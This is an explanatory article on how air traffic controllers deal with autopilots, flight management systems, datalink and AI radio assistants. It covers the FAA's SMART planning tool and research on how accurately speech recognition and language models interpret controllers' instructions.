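# How air traffic controllers work with automated and AI-assisted aircraft

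## Who does what between controller and cockpit

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving, on the ground and in the air. A controller watches a set of runways or a block of airspace and gives instructions, mostly by radio, which pilots carry out. For decades, airline pilots have done this for most of each flight by entering the instructions into an autopilot or a computer, which then steers the aircraft. Newer software, some of it built with machine learning, can propose a diversion or answer a radio call.

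Several controllers handle a flight in turn. The tower controller manages the runways and the airspace close to the airport, partly by sight. The approach controller guides departures out and lines up arrivals for landing, using radar and often working in a building some distance away. En-route controllers handle the long middle part of the flight from large centres, of which the United States has 22. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller normally talks to every aircraft in a sector on a single frequency.

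A busy en-route sector has a second person at the desk, the planner (called the "radar associate" in American facilities). The planner looks at flights that have not yet reached the sector, agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what altitude each will cross the boundary, and warns the colleague on the radio of developing conflicts. Traffic managers, who never speak to pilots, decide how many aircraft should reach an airport or a sector in a given hour, and they delay or reroute flights to fit.

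Controllers maintain separation, the minimum distance required between aircraft. En route under radar, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may legally cross directly above another with 1,000 feet between them. Near airports, where aircraft fly slower and radar updates faster, a horizontal minimum of 3 nautical miles is common. Two jets meeting head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they use up a 5-mile margin in about 19 seconds.

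### The clearance and the readback

A clearance is a controller's authorisation or instruction to fly a given route, altitude, heading or speed, or to use a runway. Suppose an airliner with the invented call sign Northline 421 is cruising at 33,000 feet, and another aircraft will cross its path at 23,000. The controller transmits, "Northline four twenty-one, descend and maintain flight level two four zero." That level is 24,000 feet, 1,000 feet above the crossing aircraft. The pilot answers, "Descend and maintain flight level two four zero, Northline four twenty-one." The controller checks this repetition, called the readback, for errors. If the pilot said "two one zero" instead, the airliner would be descending through the other aircraft's altitude, and the controller should immediately reply with "negative" and the correct level.

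People get several chances to catch a mistake in that exchange. Before speaking, the controller compares the planned descent with the traffic, and the planner may object. Both pilots hear the call, and if they disagree about the number they ask for it again. A pilot then reads the instruction back to the controller. One pilot sets 24,000 in the autopilot's altitude window while the other checks the figure, usually aloud. The controller then watches the altitude on the radar display and can challenge the crew if the aircraft goes through its cleared level. Two automatic warnings back up these checks: the conflict alert on the controller's screen, which appears when the software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and the collision avoidance system on board.

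The readback is a weaker check than it seems, because the controller has to notice a rare wrong word among many correct ones. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation by a US scientific advisory body, listed four weaknesses that controllers share with other skilled operators: they are poor at detecting unexpected, infrequent events, they tend to perceive what they expect, they have trouble projecting the paths of several aircraft at once, and their working memory is limited. Because of the first two, a controller can miss a wrong altitude that sounds like the expected one. The same panel found that controllers solve problems very effectively when the information they have is accurate and stays visible on a screen, rather than being spoken.

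Under US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general operating rules, including the duty to follow clearances, as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must explain the departure in writing afterwards if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. For example, a pilot with an engine fire can turn without permission, and the controller then has to move other aircraft out of the way. The regulation gives this authority to a person, so it is hard to apply when software flies the aircraft.

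Five pieces of equipment sit between the instruction and the aircraft's response:

- The autopilot holds the heading, altitude, speed or path that the crew selects.
- The flight management system (FMS) is the cockpit computer that stores the route and its limits and steers the autopilot along it.
- The transponder replies to radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude, which appear beside its position on the controller's screen.
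- Datalink, or CPDLC, carries text messages between controller and crew in place of some voice calls.
- Collision avoidance systems, TCAS and its successors in the ACAS family, detect a nearby aircraft and tell the crew how to avoid it, independently of the controller, through a command known as a resolution advisory.

### Three kinds of AI pilot assistant

The term "AI pilot assistant" covers products that have little in common from the controller's point of view. An advisory assistant gives the crew information or a suggestion, such as a better route around a storm. The pilots decide whether to request it, and the controller may never know that software was involved. A radio assistant converts the controller's speech into an instruction and may also compose and speak the readback. The controller is then checking whether software, rather than a pilot, recognized the instruction correctly.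 A flying assistant operates the aircraft's controls, with or without a pilot watching. One product can combine these functions, in which case it helps to consider each separately.

A National Research Council panel drew up a ten-level scale for how decisions are divided between human and computer. At level 1 the human gets no help, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action; at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto; at level 7 it acts and then reports. The panel treated information gathering separately, since a system can sense and filter a great deal without deciding anything. An advisory assistant is somewhere from level 2 to 4, and a flying assistant that changes course and then reports the change is at level 7.

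The panel also argued that the more uncertain and risky a decision's consequences are, the lower the limit on automation should be. It gave handing an aircraft over to the next controller as an example of a task that could be safely automated. It was doubtful about automation sending clearances to aircraft, because the pilot might be unable to comply or might follow the clearance incorrectly. Software in the cockpit could reduce that uncertainty by carrying out clearances exactly as received, or increase it by misinterpreting them in ways no pilot would.

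As of late 2026, the three kinds of system are at different stages. Those that fly the aircraft include emergency autoland, which regulators have certified on several light aircraft for use when the pilot can no longer fly. It appears to use little machine learning and is not approved for routine flight. AI that would replace an airline crew remains a proposal. Radio assistants are being tested, and the best-known trials are flights by the American company Merlin. Advisory systems have advanced furthest outside the cockpit. Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, use a route-planning tool named Flyways AI at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). In airliner cockpits, machine-learned advice still seems to be mostly limited to demonstrations.

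### The FAA's planning tool

Air Space Intelligence of Boston, which makes Flyways AI, also built the most prominent new AI system in American air traffic management, a ground-based system for traffic managers. Its introduction shows how a government agency brings AI into the controllers' workplace and what the people there learn about it beforehand, though it shows little about how a controller deals with an automated aircraft.

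On 15 September 2026 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told an industry dinner that AI would enter the airspace as "a slow roll" and would at first give controllers information, leaving operational decisions to them. *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) reported the remarks under a headline that AI will "assist, not replace" controllers. That wording is the headline's, but it fits what he said. Duffy added that the tools under consideration differ from the general-purpose models that have caused wider alarm. His remarks concerned software for controllers and did not address what software aircraft may carry.

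Six days later the FAA switched on SMART for the three large airports around Washington. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer that compares airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predicts where traffic will bunch up, and proposes routes and departure times before flights leave. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had made the case for it over the summer, saying in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that no FAA facility could see the whole national airspace in one picture. The contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million.

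According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI system's output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to apply them. This arrangement is at about level 4 on the 1998 scale. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told KUNR, "The machine never makes a decision." Sector controllers then receive traffic at a different time or by a different route, and separate it as before.

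The FAA's descriptions of SMART's purpose are not quite consistent. Its fact sheet says that controllers remain responsible for separation and that SMART helps them with it. But FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the launch that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Both can be true if smoother traffic makes a controller's job easier, but the FAA's early results do not measure workload. The FAA credits SMART with a part in finding better routes for 180 flights, which on average were 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days between the launch and the announcement, and Ryan's report mentions no comparison with similar flights that kept their original routes.

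On 10 November, eight weeks after Duffy's speech, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that House Democrats objected because this came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and asked what performance data had justified it. Their letter of 24 November also cited a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours on 13 November, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI*. A telecommunications fault caused the ground stop, and the CNA report does not tie it to SMART, but the lawmakers were concerned about what would back up SMART if it had an outage.

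Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, which use it to find better routes for the flight plans they file, and that it runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route around a storm that got ahead of the FAA's weather information and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. Asked what benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand, he named none, but pointed to an embedded safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems.

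SMART's separation from controllers' systems is a real safeguard, since a bad recommendation has to get past several people before it affects a flight, and a controller still keeps that flight clear of others. The record on preparation is weaker. In 1998 the National Research Council called for active user involvement in developing such tools, simulation tests with people at the controls, and gradual introduction with training. At the launch, the controllers' union said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). A letter from lawmakers dated 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), relayed accounts that frontline safety staff had learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. Those accounts are second-hand, but Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat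 on the House transportation committee, said in December that aviation unions were contradicting the FAA's assurance that controllers' procedures had not changed.

SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, sets out four roles for controllers as their tools become more automated: a decision-maker who chooses among options the software offers, a director who approves or improves its single best solution, a supervisor who assigns some aircraft to automation and can override it, and a safeguarder who watches a system that runs by itself within set limits. The plan has Europe still at level 0 in 2030, with targets of the director's level in 2035 and the safeguarder's in certain phases of flight by 2045. Most routine exchanges would then pass between machines, and voice would no longer be the main channel, so spoken readbacks would be the exception.

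### Deferring, doubting and calibrated trust

Anyone who receives a machine's output, such as a controller with a conflict alert or a manager with a proposed reroute, has to decide how much to check it. Deferring, also called over-reliance or complacency, means accepting what automation does or advises without the check the situation calls for. It is still deferring if the advice turns out to be right, because the person had no way of knowing that. Doubting, also called under-reliance or disuse, means ignoring, overriding or repeatedly checking automation that is right. This takes time and attention, and a controller who dismisses a true alert may lose separation between aircraft.

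Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable a system is in the situation at hand. A radio assistant might understand 99 calls in 100 on a quiet frequency but only 85 in 100 when two stations transmit over each other. A controller who checks it equally closely all day will check too much in the first condition or too little in the second, and an average accuracy figure would not show which. To calibrate their trust well, controllers therefore need to know the conditions in which a system fails as well as how often it fails.

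In their November letter, House Democrats asked the FAA how it measures the reliability and use of SMART's routing recommendations. Without both measurements, nobody can tell whether a manager who accepts every recommendation is just deferring to the system or has good reason to accept them.

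## How an instruction passes through the flight management system

After a pilot reads back "flight level two four zero", the crew still has to enter 24,000 feet, choose how the autopilot will get there, and check that the aircraft reaches it. Mistakes made after the readback are harder for a controller to catch, because the radio exchange sounded right and the aircraft may fly normally for several minutes.

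Much of the evidence on those mistakes comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), in which American regulators, airlines, pilots' unions, manufacturers and researchers studied how crews use automation to manage an aircraft's path.

### From the readback to the aircraft's movement

The readback can expose a misheard number, but it works less well when the instruction is long. *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022) describes a 1993 simulation in which airline pilots made more incorrect readbacks after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each. However, performance suffered when the second message came within five seconds of the first.

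The pilot then enters the instruction. Entering a heading, speed or altitude takes a few seconds on the autopilot panel, a row of knobs and small windows below the windscreen. Entering a new route or runway into the FMS, through a keypad and screen, takes much longer. A pilot can repeat an instruction perfectly and then turn the wrong knob. In one incident report the working group read, a pilot changed the airspeed instead of the heading, and the aircraft missed the radio beam that would have lined it up with the runway.

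The second pilot is supposed to catch wrong entries in the FMS. But observers on ordinary airline flights found that crews commonly skipped part of the required check, and that this rarely did any harm. The working group thought crews skipped it because the stored data is so reliable that checking seldom reveals an error. Without the full check, though, the crew can miss a mistake such as selecting a similar-looking departure from the wrong runway. A controller whose screen shows only position and altitude cannot see a wrong entry.

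Then the autopilot has to be in the right mode, which is the rule it follows. In one mode it follows the FMS route, in another it holds the heading the pilot has set, and separate modes govern climbs and descents. Setting 24,000 feet in the window does not by itself make the aircraft descend. Pilots reported to the working group's incident database that one autopilot stayed in altitude hold when they wanted to descend, and that another flew through its level because nobody had armed it to stop there. A National Academies review lists mode confusion among the drawbacks that field researchers had found in automated cockpits as early as the 1980s.

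Nobody knows how common these mode errors are. Investigators identified two in the 26 accidents that the working group reviewed and none in 20 major incidents, but pilots described several in self-reports. The group suspected that investigators often lack the data to recognise a mode error. Controllers have even less information, since the radar display does not show the mode.

The controller does see the result. If Northline 421 descends at 2,000 feet a minute and fails to stop at 24,000 feet, it will reach the altitude of the crossing aircraft, 1,000 feet below, in 30 seconds. In that time the controller has to notice the altitude, transmit a correction and wait for the crew to act on it.

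### A late runway change

An altitude takes one knob. A runway can take most of a crew's attention, as a worked example shows. Suppose Northline 421 is now descending towards a busy airport on a published arrival, a chain of waypoints with altitude and speed limits that the crew loaded from the FMS database. The arrival, invented like the call sign, splits at its third waypoint:

| Waypoint | Altitude | Speed |
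|---|---|---|
| ALDER | between 12,000 and 14,000 feet | 280 knots |
| BIRCH | at or above 10,000 feet | 250 knots |
| CEDAR | 8,000 feet | 230 knots |
| HAZEL (runway 27 left only) | 6,000 feet | 210 knots |
| MAPLE (runway 27 right only) | 6,000 feet | 210 knots |

The crew has programmed runway 27 left. Ten miles before CEDAR, the waypoint where the branches split, the controller changes the landing runway to 27 right, and the pilot reads it back correctly. Ten miles was the closest US rules allowed such a change when the working group wrote. At 300 knots over the ground, the crew has two minutes before the aircraft reaches CEDAR.

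One pilot looks down at the FMS, selects the approach to 27 right and picks the branch through MAPLE. The FMS rebuilds the route, sometimes leaving a gap (a "discontinuity") that the pilot has to close by hand. The pilot then compares each remaining waypoint, altitude and speed with the chart, because the rebuild can drop some of them, and asks the other pilot to agree to the new route before activating it. The crew also has to set up the new runway's landing beam and review the path to fly if they abandon the landing. Meanwhile, the other pilot watches the descent and answers the radio. The working group found that for some arrivals, selecting and verifying the procedure alone takes more than a minute, with one pilot's head down for most of that time.

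The descent may no longer work either. A jet normally descends about 300 feet per nautical mile, so if the branch through MAPLE is four miles shorter, the aircraft is about 1,200 feet too high. Descending more steeply tends to add speed where the chart requires the crew to slow down.

The controller sees almost none of this. If the crew forgets to change the FMS, Northline 421 crosses CEDAR at 8,000 feet and 230 knots, as published, and then turns towards HAZEL and the traffic for the other runway.

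Crews made many different errors in the incident reports. Some acknowledged the new runway but never entered it, or entered it and chose the wrong procedure. Others lost waypoints while reprogramming the FMS, or gave up on it, flew by hand and strayed off the assigned route. A few programmed everything correctly but then intervened when they should have left it alone. In one of the accidents, the crew had accepted a controller's offer of a different runway without enough time to prepare for it.

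A controller can make the change easier by giving a heading and an altitude, which a pilot can set with two knobs. That postpones the difficulty until the aircraft rejoins the arrival, when the controller and crew have to agree on which published limits apply again. The crew can also refuse the clearance by answering "unable". Pilots are reluctant to do this, and the working group wanted airlines to encourage it when appropriate.

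Sometimes the crew sees an instruction as a change and the controller does not. Crews often program the runway they expect while still at the gate. If the controller later assigns a different one, the crew has to reprogram, but the controller is assigning a runway for the first time.

### Why the same clearance produces different paths

Two aircraft can follow the same clearance correctly and still fly different tracks, because the path of a turn depends on speed and bank angle. At most waypoints the FMS begins the turn early so that the aircraft joins the next leg without overshooting. In still air, an aircraft flying at speed *v* with bank angle *φ* turns with radius *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To change course by an angle *θ*, it starts the turn *r* tan(*θ*/2) before the waypoint.

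For a right-angle turn at 250 knots and 25 degrees of bank, that distance is about 2 nautical miles. It increases to 2.8 miles at 300 knots, or to 3.4 miles at 250 knots with the bank limited to 15 degrees. A difference of more than a mile matters when the separation minimum is 3 miles. *Guidelines for mitigating pilot errors in use of flight deck automation* (Rogers, 2011), a Honeywell study for the FAA, lists the mismatch between how the FMS turns and how controllers expect it to turn as a cause of subtle sideways deviations.

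Vertical paths differ too. The FMS uses the aircraft's weight, the forecast wind and the planned speed to calculate where to start the descent. Two airliners cleared to descend on the same arrival may therefore start down several miles apart and cross ALDER at 12,000 and 14,000 feet, both legally. The manufacturer also makes a difference. Miller and Rodriguez (2013), of the research organisation MITRE, pointed out that procedure designers work from FAA orders while FMS makers build to separate equipment standards, and that performance differences between products could significantly affect air traffic control.

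Crews also differ in how they use automation. The working group found that some airlines let pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate, while others required as much as circumstances allowed. After a controller disrupted a planned descent, most crews let the autopilot continue with its own calculation, even when intervening would have produced a better path. A controller who has just seen one crew recover quickly from a shortcut may therefore overestimate how quickly the next crew will.

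### What the working group found about controllers

The working group reviewed the 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which came from around the world, and 734 confidential incident reports filed in the United States between 2001 and 2007. It also used summary data from trained observers on 9,155 airline flights, and more than 2,200 of the observers' written accounts. It interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

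Communication errors between pilots and people outside the cockpit played a part in more than a quarter of the 26 accidents, and most of those errors involved air traffic services. In 10 percent of the accidents (two or three), a clearance was itself a threat, the group's term for anything that complicates a flight and may reduce its safety margin. Of the incident reports, 60 percent included an error in using the flight management computer. The group selected these accidents and incidents because they concerned flight path management, so the percentages do not apply to accidents or incidents in general.

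The observers' accounts give a fuller picture of everyday flying. A change from the controller was a factor in about 30 percent of cases where crews handled the automation poorly before take-off. During descent and landing, such changes appeared in only 16 percent of the accounts, but more than nine in ten of those ended badly in some way, for instance with a missed altitude limit. Controllers' changes also featured in nearly 60 percent of the outstanding ratings, and the best crews had anticipated the change and knew the automation's modes. This weakens any simple argument for leaving programmed flights alone. Doing so would also be impractical, since one airline told the group that only one flight in ten went as originally entered in the FMS.

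Controllers meant many of the changes as favours. A controller who offers a shorter route or cancels an altitude limit may not realise how much work that creates in the cockpit. The group found that air traffic personnel often do not know enough about what aircraft can do or how procedures and clearances affect flight deck operations, so some clearances do not suit the aircraft that receive them. Voluntary reports described initial training that did not cover how different aircraft descend, or how to take an aircraft off a published procedure and put it back on. Each facility wrote its own training for the new continuous descents, and some discovered gaps in it only after the procedures were in use.

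This finding is plausible, but it rests on interviews, the members' expertise and related reports. Nobody tested controllers' knowledge, and the membership list includes no controllers' union. The group recommended teaching air traffic personnel about flight deck systems and the effects of amended clearances. It also called for the same wording across countries and better planning of runway changes.

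Some of this has happened. In 2014 the FAA introduced "climb via", a phrase with which a controller clears a departing aircraft to follow all the published altitude limits at once. The group had complained that safety paperwork was delaying it. In 2022 the agency issued new advice to airlines on managing the flight path. Congress took an interest in the controllers' side. The working group had attributed some interventions to a lack of good tools for merging and spacing traffic. *FAA Deployment of Controller Tools for PBN* (2015), an inspector general's audit, examined the FAA's progress with such tools and whether they met controllers' needs. None of these steps measured what controllers know about the cockpit. One of the group's co-chairs argued in HindSight (2014), a European air traffic safety magazine, that automation had not reduced the knowledge and skill that controllers need.

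### Datalink: what text fixes and what it breaks

Controllers build datalink messages from standard phrases and address each one to a single aircraft. The crew answers WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE or STANDBY. In suitably equipped aircraft, pilots can load a route from the message straight into the FMS, where they review it before activating it.

This removes several of the errors described above. The crew cannot mishear a text message, another aircraft with a similar call sign is unlikely to answer it, and nobody has to type a dozen waypoints. The working group expected that sending data directly to the FMS would greatly reduce workload and errors, but airlines worried that pilots who no longer worked out the numbers themselves would become worse at noticing wrong ones.

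But WILCO gives the controller less information than a readback, because it shows that the crew accepted the message but not how they understood it. Cardosi and Lennertz note that the crew has to correctly read the clearance, interpret it and enter it in the FMS. In more than 4,000 official reports of pilot deviations over the ocean and en route, they found crews who read what they expected to see, and some who mistook a controller's question for permission. The most common error with datalink clearances involved conditional ones, which tie an action to a time or place.

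A typical message is "AT 1205 CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN F380". Crews sometimes overlook the time and climb at once. In 1999, both pilots of an airliner over the Pacific printed the clearance, read it and began climbing nearly half an hour early. A crew over the Atlantic also climbed early in 2008, and reported having seen the climb they were hoping for. Fatigue may have contributed to both errors.

Habit probably also leads some pilots to climb too early. Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019) counted messages sent by US oceanic controllers in *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*. In 2017 the New York centre sent "climb to reach [level] by [time]", which allows an immediate climb, 50,695 times. It sent "at [time] climb to [level]", which forbids climbing before the stated time, only 1,319 times. An earlier study had found the greatest risk where controllers put both phrases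 in one message, and Lennertz and colleagues concluded that pilots act on the familiar phrase without taking in the rare one.

The international remedy is to begin the message with "MAINTAIN" and the current level. From 2014 to 2017, New York did so in about 95 percent of the combined messages. This does not reliably prevent early climbs. The 2008 message began that way, and the crew still climbed early. OPSGROUP's *Oceanic Errors in the North Atlantic/NAT Region* describes another case in which the message began that way, and the controller discovered the mistake because the crew reported leaving their level.

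Reviewers attributed 46 large altitude deviations over the North Atlantic in 2017 to pilots. Of these, 26 followed datalink clearances and 10 followed voice clearances. Because nobody knew how many clearances were sent by each method, these figures do not show that datalink is more dangerous than voice. Nine of the 46 deviations involved a conditional clearance.

Lennertz and colleagues noted in 2019 that some aircraft could remind a crew when a conditional climb was due, but none could load one and carry it out at the right time. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes a warning for crews that act too early. If the crew changes the altitude window by more than 150 feet before the condition applies, the FMS displays "CLEARANCE COND NOT MET".

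In December 2024, the Canadian centre at Gander, which handles much of the North Atlantic, stopped issuing a separate oceanic clearance to every flight and began sending a route by datalink only when it differed from the flight plan. Crews often loaded these routes late or incorrectly, according to the FAA's January 2026 notice *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*. Some read "CLEARED TO [point] VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE" as permission to fly directly to the point. Others thought "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE" confirmed the original plan, when it meant they had a new route.

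As a check, Gander's controllers send "CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE" about five minutes after the WILCO, and the crew should reply once the new route is in the FMS. The reply works rather like a readback, but with the aircraft's own data instead of a pilot's voice. Many crews replied too soon. OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks Crew Confusion and Errors* explains that the aircraft then sends back the old route. The controller then gets an alert that the aircraft does not match its clearance.

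Gander's domestic controllers went back to amending routes by voice in May 2025. That October, the centre said it intended to resume the datalink messages, possibly before summer 2026. The FAA advised training managers and pilots to review their procedures. The business aviation association NBAA (2026) saw the episode as a sign of a wider misunderstanding of oceanic procedures among crews.

### Seeing the cockpit's settings on the controller's screen

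Over land, a controller may be able to notice a cockpit error before the aircraft acts on it. Many airliners have a transponder that can send the altitude set on the autopilot panel along with its usual reply to the radar. The controller's display can show this selected altitude beside the aircraft's actual altitude, and software can compare it with the cleared level the controller has recorded.

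Suppose the pilot of Northline 421 reads back 24,000 feet but sets 21,000. Descending from 33,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft takes four and a half minutes to reach its cleared level. With the downlink, a mismatch warning can appear soon after the pilot lets go of the knob, whereas without it the controller doesn't learn of the mistake until the aircraft reaches that level.

The warning covers only that one setting, so it misses an autopilot in the wrong mode or a pilot who flies by hand through a correctly set altitude. If the controller mistakenly clears the aircraft to 21,000 and records 21,000, the two figures match and no warning appears. The comparison also works only if the controller has recorded the clearance, a task that speech recognition might take over.

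This kind of warning is difficult to use on published arrivals because many crews set the lowest altitude of the whole procedure, here 6,000 feet, and rely on the FMS to observe the limits on the way down. The panel then correctly shows 6,000 feet while the aircraft should be at 8,000 over CEDAR. Software has to allow for this practice to avoid false warnings, but it then cannot use the selected altitude to detect whether the FMS has lost the limit at CEDAR.

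The controller needs the FMS's predicted path for that. Some newer aircraft can send it by datalink as a list of upcoming waypoints, with the expected altitude and time at each. Ground software can compare this list with the cleared route. In the runway example, the software would detect HAZEL in place of MAPLE before the aircraft reached CEDAR. It could also detect a dropped altitude limit.

A predicted path shows where the aircraft would go if the autopilot followed the FMS. If the crew is instead flying a heading assigned by the controller, the aircraft may be going somewhere else. The prediction can also be out of date or based on a wrong wind forecast, and the aircraft may still be sending the old route while the crew is reprogramming the FMS. Gander's alerts had this last problem. They were accurate about the route in the FMS, but a controller still had to spend time sorting out each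 one, and the FAA warned that this sometimes took time away from more important work.

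## Software that listens and answers on the radio

Controllers still give most clearances by voice, so a radio assistant has to turn their speech into autopilot commands and reply aloud. A mistake at any step can send the aircraft somewhere the controller did not intend.

### From sound to movement

Suppose Northline 421 carries such an assistant, and the controller transmits, "Northline four twenty-one, descend and maintain flight level two four zero." The assistant receives whatever comes through the aircraft's radio, including static and fragments of other calls. Speech recognition software converts the sound into words. (Emergency autoland skips all this, because it broadcasts scripted announcements and takes no instructions.)

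The assistant then has to decide whether the call is for its own aircraft, since everyone on the frequency receives the same transmissions. During test flights in Alaska in 2023, software on one Cessna Caravan detected 4,102 transmissions, only 11 percent of them for that aircraft, according to Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), written for the FAA. Controllers addressed the Cessna as "caravan", "november" or "experimental", often shortened its registration to the last three characters, and at least once called it a Navajo, a different type of aircraft.

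Recognition software can use a list of nearby aircraft to pick the call sign that best fits the sound. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used such lists in *ATCCaps* to label 170,385 recorded transmissions. The method repairs many misheard call signs, but it can pick a similar one if the right aircraft is missing from the list. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, a 2022 paper on software for controllers' workstations, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues found that the surveillance data for their Icelandic recordings lacked about 10 percent of the call signs spoken. A cockpit assistant always has its own aircraft's call sign, but it could still answer a call meant for an aircraft with a similar one.

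Heavy noise makes matching harder. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) describes a method that uses the command and the positions of nearby aircraft to recover a call sign the recognition software has missed. According to the paper, the usual collections of air traffic speech contain few very noisy recordings. Li and colleagues also dropped the noisier clips from their training data. Software developed on such collections may do worse on noisy radio than its published results suggest.

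Next, the assistant extracts the instruction's action (descend), value (24,000 feet) and any condition. Of the 500 transmissions analysed in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), 188 contained more than one action and 264 contained a condition. Software can easily miss a condition. An Icelandic controller who says "on conversion normal speed" is telling the crew to resume normal speed when the aircraft changes from one way of measuring speed to another, which could be 20 minutes later. The software that Helmke and colleagues tested ignored "on conversion" until trials with controllers revealed the problem and the researchers changed the program by hand.

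The researchers compared that program, which uses hand-written rules, with a neural network trained on examples. The rule-based program did somewhat better. The network was easier to adapt to a new airport, but it sometimes produced nonsense from a straightforward call, and they expected it to be harder to certify.

Before acting, the assistant can check the instruction against the aircraft's current state. Northline 421 is at 33,000 feet and cannot descend to 34,000, so "three four zero" should prompt a request to repeat the call. But the check would not catch "two one zero", because a descent to 21,000 feet is as plausible as one to 24,000. Finally, the assistant speaks the readback in a synthetic voice and either sends the command to the autopilot or asks a pilot to approve it.

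### Word errors and wrong instructions

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. The call to Northline 421 has 11 words, counting "twenty-one" as one, so a single mistake gives an error rate of 9 percent. The rate is the same whether the software drops "and", which doesn't change the instruction, or changes "four" to "one" in the flight level, which sends the airliner down through another aircraft's altitude.

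The rate also depends heavily on the recordings. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites 15.08 percent for a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, tuned on real air traffic recordings. *ASTRA* (2026) cites 1.19 percent for another tuned version, tested on clean speech from a simulation. Both versions date from 2024.

Helmke and colleagues measured word errors and understanding on the same speech, from London approach control and Icelandic en-route control. These are the results for their rule-based program:

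| Speaker | Word error rate | Commands extracted correctly | Commands extracted wrongly | Correct from a perfect transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London controllers | 2.8% | 93.2% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| London pilots | 7.1% | 79.9% | 11.5% | 91.5% |
| Icelandic controllers | 2.9% | 92.3% | 4.3% | 93.9% |
| Icelandic pilots | 10.4% | 71.3% | 9.7% | 88.3% |

Even with a perfect transcript, the program missed or misinterpreted about 4 to 6 percent of controllers' commands, so better speech recognition would solve only part of the problem. Separating the two kinds of error is also useful, because an assistant that extracts nothing can ask the controller to repeat the call, whereas one that extracts the wrong altitude will probably proceed without asking.

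The rows for controllers' speech are the relevant ones for a cockpit assistant, but they may overstate how well it would perform. The software in this study was built for the controller's side of the radio, where the pilots' voices are the ones with poor sound quality. A cockpit assistant would hear the controller over the radio.

More recent tests use large language models to extract the instruction. *Structured Command Extraction from ATC Communications Using Open and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Mekerishvili, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 496 transmissions from a Dutch air traffic simulator. Results were scored by F1, which falls when software misses items or extracts wrong ones and is 1 when it does neither. The best model scored 0.95 on transcripts typed by people and 0.86 on transcripts from a tuned version of Whisper.

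*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a harder test. The test gave general-purpose language models 1,000 transmissions from the ground frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport, and a call counted as fully correct only if the model identified the action and every critical detail. From clean transcripts, the best model, GPT-5.1, got 42 percent of calls fully correct. The leading models were good at call signs, but several models did badly on runways.

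The researchers also ran recordings through speech recognition and passed the output to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. The share of fully correct calls fell from 16 percent to zero. This is good evidence against connecting a general-purpose model to an aircraft radio. It doesn't show that a purpose-built assistant would fail so completely, because nobody had tuned the language models for air traffic control, and GPT-4o-mini was weak even with perfect text.

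Slow replies are another obstacle. GPT-5.1 averaged 4 seconds per call and the two Gemini models about 15, not counting speech recognition. A controller who gets no answer for several seconds may repeat the call or start talking to another aircraft. Voice delays cause the same problem for remote pilots.

### Twenty instructions on one flight

A small error rate per instruction adds up over a flight. Suppose the assistant interprets 97 percent of instructions correctly and a flight receives 20. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent.

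Both numbers are plausible. The 3 percent error rate is slightly lower than the wrong-command rates for controllers in the table above. On 12 of Merlin's Alaskan test flights, controllers made 270 calls that required the pilot to act or reply, about 22 per flight.

Suppose the software misunderstands 3 percent of instructions and the controller catches 95 percent of those errors in the readback. The chance that an instruction is misunderstood and the controller doesn't catch the error is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15 percent. If each flight receives 20 instructions, about 3 percent of flights will have at least one uncaught error.

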